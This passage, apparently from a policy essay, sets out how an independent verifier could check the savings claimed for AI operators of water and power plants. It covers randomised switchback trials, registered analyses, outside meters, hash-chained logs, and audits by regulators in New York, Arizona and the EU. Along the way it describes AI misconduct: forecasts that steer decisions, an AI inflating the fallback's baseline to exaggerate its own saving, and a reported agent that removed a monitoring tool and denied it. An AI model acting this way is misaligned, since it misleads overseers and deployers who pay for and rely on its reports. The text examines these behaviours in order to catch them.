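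Separate forecasts for each controller avoid some of this trouble. Boeken and colleagues point out that a forecast of many Covid cases can lead to restrictions that prevent them, whereas separate forecasts with and without restrictions can both be right. Separate forecasts also work for a plant if they affect it only through the choice of controller. They fail if staff take extra care that week after reading that the fallback will probably miss its budget. When the controller is chosen by a coin toss with fixed odds, the verifier can prevent this by keeping the forecasts sealed until the week is over.

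### Does anything respond to the score?

A verifier's score can make a trained model more honest only if it affects further training, the deployer's choice between models, or the seller's income. A possible exception is a model that learned in training to seek reward, which might respond if it expected someone to grade its forecasts.

In Hudson's toy experiment, a model trained with ordinary scores learned to steer decisions. Its forecasts became more accurate for whichever action the decision-maker chose, but less accurate across all actions. Competitive scoring prevented this and reduced steering in a model that had already learned it.

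A weekly switchback produces only 52 scores a year, probably far too few to train a large model. Developers could instead train it on simulated plants, where they can run both controllers every week and score both forecasts. But honesty learned in a simulator may not carry over to a real plant, where the AI may detect that nobody can check the forecast for the controller that didn't run.

The overseer can use the forecasts as evidence even if the scores don't affect the AI's training. Suppose the AI accurately predicts 90 MWh for its own weeks but predicts 100 MWh for the fallback's weeks, which really average 95. It then claims a saving of 10 MWh, twice the true saving of 5. A year of fair weekly coin tosses gives about 26 fallback weeks. If the weekly forecast error has a standard deviation of about 8 MWh, the average error of 5 MWh has a standard error of about 1.6, so the overseer would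 clearly see the exaggeration.

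## What an independent verifier of an AI operator needs

An overseer can catch that exaggeration only if somebody has run the plant without the AI for 26 weeks and kept the meter readings. The deployer normally controls both the plant and the readings, and it may have little to gain from such a test. A verifier therefore needs some authority over the deployer and a procedure that nobody can change once the results are in.

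### Registering the claim

Take an invented water company that uses about 100 MWh of electricity a day for pumping. The seller of its AI operator says that the AI cuts this by 8 percent, and the company pays the seller half of the saving. A verification could go through five steps:

| Step | False claim it could expose |
|---|---|
| Register the claim, comparator, measures and analysis | A saving found by trying many calculations and keeping the best |
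| Take readings from meters outside the AI's control | A saving that exists only in the seller's data |
| Log inputs, actions, overrides and software versions | Credit for work done by staff or by an older version of the AI |
| Rerun the analysis and try alternatives | A saving that depends on one convenient assumption |
| Publish every result with its uncertainty | A "typical" saving taken from the best few sites |

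The deployer registers a claim by giving the verifier a dated copy before anyone has seen the results. The water company might predict that from March to August the AI will use at least 5 percent less electricity than the current pumping schedule would after an engineer had spent two weeks retuning it. The claim would name the meter, the method for choosing which days the AI runs the pumps, the hours of data to discard after each handover and the formula for the saving. It should also set limits for water pressure and tank levels, because an AI can save electricity by letting the pressure drop.

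The deployer has to commit to one analysis because it could choose from many. If the AI saves nothing and each calculation has a 5 percent chance of showing a significant saving, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten independent calculations will show one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real calculations share the same data, so the chance would be lower, though still above 5 percent. Plans can change for good reasons, such as a broken pump, so the register can accept dated amendments, and the verifier can report the result under both the old and new plans.

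Many claims, including NextEra's $20 million, are made only after the event. A verifier can still commit to an analysis before seeing the results. The deployer first hands over only its records from before the AI took over. The verifier builds a baseline model from them, files it, and only then opens the records from the period when the AI was in charge. The deployer has seen all the records and could still submit only its best sites, so it should register each site on the day it installs the AI.

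### Meters the AI cannot touch

The readings should come from a meter that neither the AI nor its seller can alter, and they should reach the verifier without passing through the seller's software. The water company's electricity supplier has such a meter for billing. Independent readings are harder to get for a power utility because it owns its meters. For savings on dispatch, the nearest equivalents are fuel suppliers' invoices and the records of the regional grid operator, if there is one.

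Gaps in the data can create a false saving even if every recorded number is right. If a fallback controller uses 100 MWh a day and an AI averages 98, the AI saves 2 percent. But suppose the seller's software loses the readings for the AI's worst two days in 20, which averaged 134 MWh, and fills the gap with the average of the other 18 days, which is 94. The saving now appears to be 6 percent. A verifier could detect the problem by comparing the software's total for 20 AI days and 20 fallback days, 3,880 MWh, with the 3,960 MWh on the supplier's bill.

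Some sellers offer to verify their own results. Emerald AI makes software that reduces data centres' power use when the grid needs it. In Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, the company's head of product says the software also gives the utility "telemetry, verification, and event compliance reporting". A utility can check those reports against its own meter at the site. But the meter can't show how much power the data centre would have used otherwise, and the utility should not take that estimate from the same software.

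### Logs that can settle an argument

A verifier needs logs as well as meter readings to help establish who or what produced an outcome. Each log entry should contain the readings the AI received, the command it sent, whether the equipment carried it out, any override by staff and the software version. At the water company, staff might have taken over on a dozen hot afternoons when the AI was about to empty a tank. Without a record of those overrides, the verifier would credit the AI with the staff's work.

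A verifier needs version numbers because developers keep changing their software. An AI that saved 8 percent for nine months and nothing for three months after an update has saved 6 percent over the year. The deployer can truthfully report 6 percent even though the version now running the pumps saves nothing.

Deployers can make old log entries hard to alter undetected. A *hash* is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the code. If each entry contains the hash of the one before, and the verifier receives the latest hash every night, anyone who rewrites an old entry will produce a chain that no longer matches the verifier's copy. This doesn't catch entries that were false when written, so equipment outside the AI should write the log, especially since OpenAI has reported an agent that removed a monitoring tool and denied it.

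The AI also needs its own user account, or the verifier can't tell its commands from those of staff in the log. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that three-quarters of organisations say they don't fully oversee the accounts of agents and other AI tools. That figure covers organisations in general, so utilities may do better or worse.

A verifier can't count on rerunning the AI later to find out what it did. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that AI systems are difficult to reproduce because their behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies, and on models that can respond differently to the same input. The log therefore has to capture the command when the AI gives it. A Utility Dive article on grid-security monitoring likewise warns utilities that reconstructing an AI's reasons after auditors arrive may be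 worse than admitting they have no explanation.

Utilities may be far from this standard. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) cites one expert who believes that most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them. If the expert is right, these utilities could still verify an average saving, because a randomised trial needs only the schedule and the meter readings. But they would struggle to verify that an AI had prevented a particular blackout, because that depends on what the AI saw and did at the time.

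### Rerunning the analysis

The verifier repeats the registered calculation from the raw readings, not from the deployer's summary, and then tries reasonable alternatives. The water company's results might look like this:

| Calculation | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Registered: randomly chosen AI days against the retuned schedule | 3.1% |
| The same, discarding six hours after each handover instead of two | 2.6% |
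| The same, leaving out two weeks of pipe repairs | 3.5% |
| Weather-adjusted baseline from last year, under the old schedule | 7.9% |

The seller calculated the 8 percent saving correctly, but most of it came from replacing a neglected schedule, and an engineer achieved that part in two weeks. If daily use varies by about 8 percent after adjusting for weather and the days are independent, six months of random switching gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 5.4 percent for the registered saving. The verifier can therefore reject the 8 percent but can't quite rule out the registered 5 percent.

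The verifier should publish all four figures and mark the first as the registered one. It should also state the AI's version, the period covered, the number of overrides, any breach of the pressure limits and what the AI cost to run. The contract should guarantee publication from the start so that the deployer can't block a disappointing result.

### The powers behind the procedure

A verifier can do most of this only if the deployer has to cooperate. The overseer should appoint and pay the verifier, as the researchers did for auditors in the Gujarat trial, and should give it access to raw data and the software in use.

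American regulators already do something similar. New York's Public Service Commission chose a consulting firm, NorthStar, in September 2023 to evaluate two electricity and gas companies, NYSEG and RG&E. *NYSEG And RG&E Audit Alleges Multiple Violations* (Miller, 2025) reports that NorthStar found the companies had not followed the rules for reporting their emergency response times. So a regulator can send an outsider to check what a utility reports about itself. But the commission released the audit in May 2025, some 20 months after choosing the firm, and a deployer could update an AI operator many times in that period.

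The most unusual power a verifier needs is to order a comparison, either by switching the AI off for certain periods or by keeping some sites without it. The deployer's existing records, however complete, may contain no usable comparison. Plant staff should be able to refuse a switch on safety grounds, but they should record the reason. The verifier should publish how often they refused, since a deployer could otherwise call every inconvenient day unsafe.

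The overseer also needs the power to withhold payment. At $100 per MWh, the water company spends $3.65 million a year on pumping. Half of an 8 percent saving would pay the seller $146,000 a year, and half of the verified 3.1 percent would pay it about $57,000. The company could pay the smaller amount while the trial continues and put the difference in escrow. If the seller had to wait for the difference until the range narrowed, it would have a reason to help with measurement.

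Withholding autonomy may influence a deployer more than withholding money if the deployer mainly wants to reduce staff. An AI could start by giving advice, then set the controls within a narrow range, and then within the full range, advancing only after a verified period at each stage. Savings alone can't justify a wider range, because an AI that runs a network closer to its limits may save money until it causes a failure. The overseer needs a separate safety assessment before widening the range.

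### Keeping the fallback honest

A fallback controller's performance declines over time if nobody updates it. The water company's fallback, a retuned schedule, uses 100 MWh a day, and the AI uses 96.9. Over the next three years, the town builds new estates and replaces some pipes. The AI adapts and still uses 96.9 MWh to pump the same amount of water, but nobody updates the schedule, and its use rises by 2 percent a year to 106.1. The measured saving grows from 3.1 to 8.7 percent although the AI hasn't improved. A randomised trial would also give 8.7 percent, because randomisation makes the comparison fair but doesn't correct for the outdated schedule.

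The verifier can measure this decay by asking an engineer to spend a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, retuning the fallback before each trial. The verifier can then run the old and new settings on alternate weeks, or in a tested simulator, to see how much of the apparent saving came from neglect. The engineer shouldn't work for the seller, because the seller earns more if the fallback performs badly.

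If the fallback is a team of people, they have to keep practising. The deployer could give them regular shifts in charge, including some difficult ones, because operators who take over only on mild afternoons will be unprepared for a storm. Every year, the verifier could have them work through the same set of recorded days in a training simulator, in a different order. Because the days are the same, a decline in the results would suggest that the staff had lost skill, though turnover could also explain it.

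Measuring the AI's benefit requires maintaining the fallback system until everyone accepts that the AI is better and the plant has another safe way to run without it. After that, deployers may fairly object to maintaining a system they no longer need. An overseer judging what would happen if the AI failed tonight should still assess the fallback in its actual condition.

### What regulators have asked for so far

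On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities must file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks, Utility Dive reports. They must also say whether each use relies on classical machine learning or generative AI. They will report twice a year, and the first filings were due within 60 days, by about mid-November (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

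The commission's concerns include cyberattacks, privacy, bias and invented output. The reported requirements don't include showing how a utility measured a benefit, although the commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that some of the AI work "already has resulted in benefits to New Yorkers". The inventory is still a sensible start, because the regulators admitted that the extent of AI use in the state's utilities was unclear. With little extra work, they could also ask utilities to list any benefit claimed for each system, what it was measured against, and who measured it.

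Arizona's utility regulator had opened a similar inquiry on 24 March, covering electric, gas and larger water utilities. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove*, an opinion article, identifies one of the inquiry's main subjects as *rate recovery*, meaning whether a utility may charge customers for its AI. Rate recovery could give a regulator a strong reason to check benefits, because utilities generally earn a return on approved capital investment and so could profit from an AI system that saved their customers nothing. A regulator could approve the cost on condition that a verifier later confirms the saving.

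### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12) and to allow people to oversee them and intervene (Article 14). According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an AI system for critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity.

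In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that these duties apply to critical infrastructure only from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. According to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. Some cities may therefore have longer to bring existing traffic systems into line.

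Many AI operators that claim savings may be exempt from these duties. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that don't themselves perform a direct protective function. An AI that shuts a valve before a main bursts would probably count as a safety component, but one that only schedules pumps for when electricity is cheap might not, even though its owner may claim larger financial benefits.

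The EU AI Act would give a verifier useful material, but it would not establish whether the claimed benefits are real. Its logging rules are meant for tracing risks, and deployers must keep the logs for only six months at minimum, which may be too short to check a saving measured over a year. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets providers of these infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside body.

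### Do the auditing proposals reach benefits?

The EEPower article makes the most detailed proposal for utilities. It recommends tamper-proof logs, a record of every retraining, third-party validation, and human authority over any action that changes the state of the grid. It also says regulators need to know a system's performance record. A verifier could use all of this, but a record of good performance under the AI doesn't show how the grid would have performed without it.

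eMite's *Delivering AI Observability and Decision Accountability in Utilities*, from a company that sells monitoring software, comes a little closer. It describes a utility that wanted "evidence that AI outputs supported regulated performance metrics". That wording leaves the standard of proof open. If leaks fell in a year when the AI advised on repairs, the utility could say that the AI had supported the result, even if mild weather had caused it.

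*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, offers three questions for checking a claim, which are what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The guide mainly covers claims about capability, such as when a developer infers general reasoning ability from results on multiple-choice science questions. It notes that the same approach could test claims about an AI's effects on the world.

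The questions work quite well for claims about savings. Asking them would have exposed the City of Boston's error in restating Google's "up to 10%" as a "10% average reduction". For NextEra's $20 million claim, a verifier would get stuck on the second question, because the company hasn't said what it compared.

But the questions don't cover how to estimate Y(0). The guide distinguishes a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from a *construct*, an abstract quality such as intelligence. A saving fits neither category well, because even perfect meters record only the electricity that was used, not what would have been used without the AI. A verifier would have to add a trial or a tested baseline to the framework.

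### Is it worth the trouble?

Cost is the strongest objection to a trial at small sites. The water company's trial turns the AI off for about 92 days, which forgoes roughly $28,000 if the AI's true savings are 3.1 percent. If the verifier charges $60,000, the total is about $88,000, or about as much as the company would overpay the seller in one year. That is worthwhile under a five-year contract, but it would be wasteful for a company a tenth of the size, which would do better to share a trial with similar companies.

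At a large utility, the fee is small compared with the savings lost on days without the AI. If an AI really saved $20 million a year, 41 days without it would cost about $2.2 million. Using the fallback on a fifth of the days instead of half makes the trial longer but cheaper. A trial with 26 fallback days and 103 AI days would forgo about $1.4 million and, if the days are independent, would be as precise as one with 41 of each. The utility loses this money only if the AI works as claimed.

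Security concerns justify limiting what a verifier sees more than they justify refusing verification. To estimate an average saving, the verifier needs daily energy totals, the weather and the dates when the AI was switched on or off, none of which reveals the network's layout. Replaying an emergency requires far more sensitive data. The EEPower article points to existing security rules for the North American grid, which allow confidential filings and review by cleared people, as a way to handle such data. The verifier could also test its code on invented data, then send it to the deployer and receive only the results. It should pass each switching instruction to plant staff, because a remote switch for the AI would give attackers another way in.

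Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than sellers may suggest. The verifier can run a trial without knowing how the AI works, and a hash can confirm that the version tested is the version in use without revealing its workings. Confirming the version is harder if the seller runs the model on its own servers and can change it without telling anyone. The verifier would then depend on the seller's word, backed by a contractual penalty for unannounced changes. The seller must still tell the verifier if it trained the AI to maximise its measured saving, because such an AI might have learned to inflate the baseline.

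The shortage of skilled verifiers is harder to fix. The work requires statistics, control engineering and some understanding of AI, and few people are likely to have all three. Small teams can combine these skills, and energy auditors already know a good deal about baselines. Regulators could also agree on a standard trial for common equipment such as chillers and pumps, so that each verifier doesn't have to design one.

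Verifiers will be tempted to save time by checking claims with AI, perhaps the same model that wrote them, but that checker could miss the same errors the operator missed. Suppose 10 percent of the AI operator's reports contain a serious error. A checker that misses 20 percent of errors, whatever their kind, lets 2 percent of reports through with an error. If the checker shares the operator's weaknesses and misses 80 percent of its errors, 8 percent get through. Using a different model may help, but different developers train on much of the same material, and AI judges from several developers did poorly at spotting false reports of success.

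It is safer to have the checking AI write analysis code that people can inspect and run on the raw readings. The overseer can also test the whole process by taking records from a plant that never had an AI, adding an artificial saving of known size, and checking whether the verifier finds it. Some of these test cases should contain no saving. The checking AI should treat the operator's reports and logs only as data, because it could otherwise follow a sentence in them as an instruction.

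### Levels of checking

Few claims deserve the full procedure. The following scheme is a synthesis of the methods and cases above and not an existing standard:

| Level | When it applies | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Publicity, with no payment or authority depending on the claim | The deployer states the comparator, formula, period and margin of error, and keeps the data |
| 2. Independent recalculation | Modest payments, or savings that enter a budget | A registered analysis, outside meter data and a rerun by the verifier |
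| 3. Ordered comparison | Large payments, costs passed to customers, or wider autonomy | Random on-off periods or a random order of installation, against a maintained fallback |
| 4. Standing verification | An AI whose failure could cut off an essential service, or a claim that it prevented a disaster | Continuous protected logs, replays in a simulator the verifier has tested, and new checks after major updates |

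The budget for verifying a claim should depend on how much is at stake. A reasonable starting point might be up to a tenth of the money that depends on the claim, and more where people could be hurt. A claim should move up a level when it is put to a use with higher stakes. NextEra's $20 million claim needs only disclosure while it is just a remark at a press event, but it would need an ordered comparison if a regulator relied on it to let a utility charge customers for the software.

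Some deployers can reach a high standard with little extra work. Santee Cooper would mainly have to keep its old weather forecasts. Vancouver could meet the third level by randomising the order of its retimings, if someone other than Google measured the results.

Claims at the fourth level are the most expensive to check and will probably remain the least certain. A verifier who can't replay an event convincingly should publish the result as "unproven", and the overseer should not pay for the claimed prevention of a disaster. It can still pay for what the verifier can confirm, such as keeping reserves available, responding to alarms in time and handing over safely to a working fallback.
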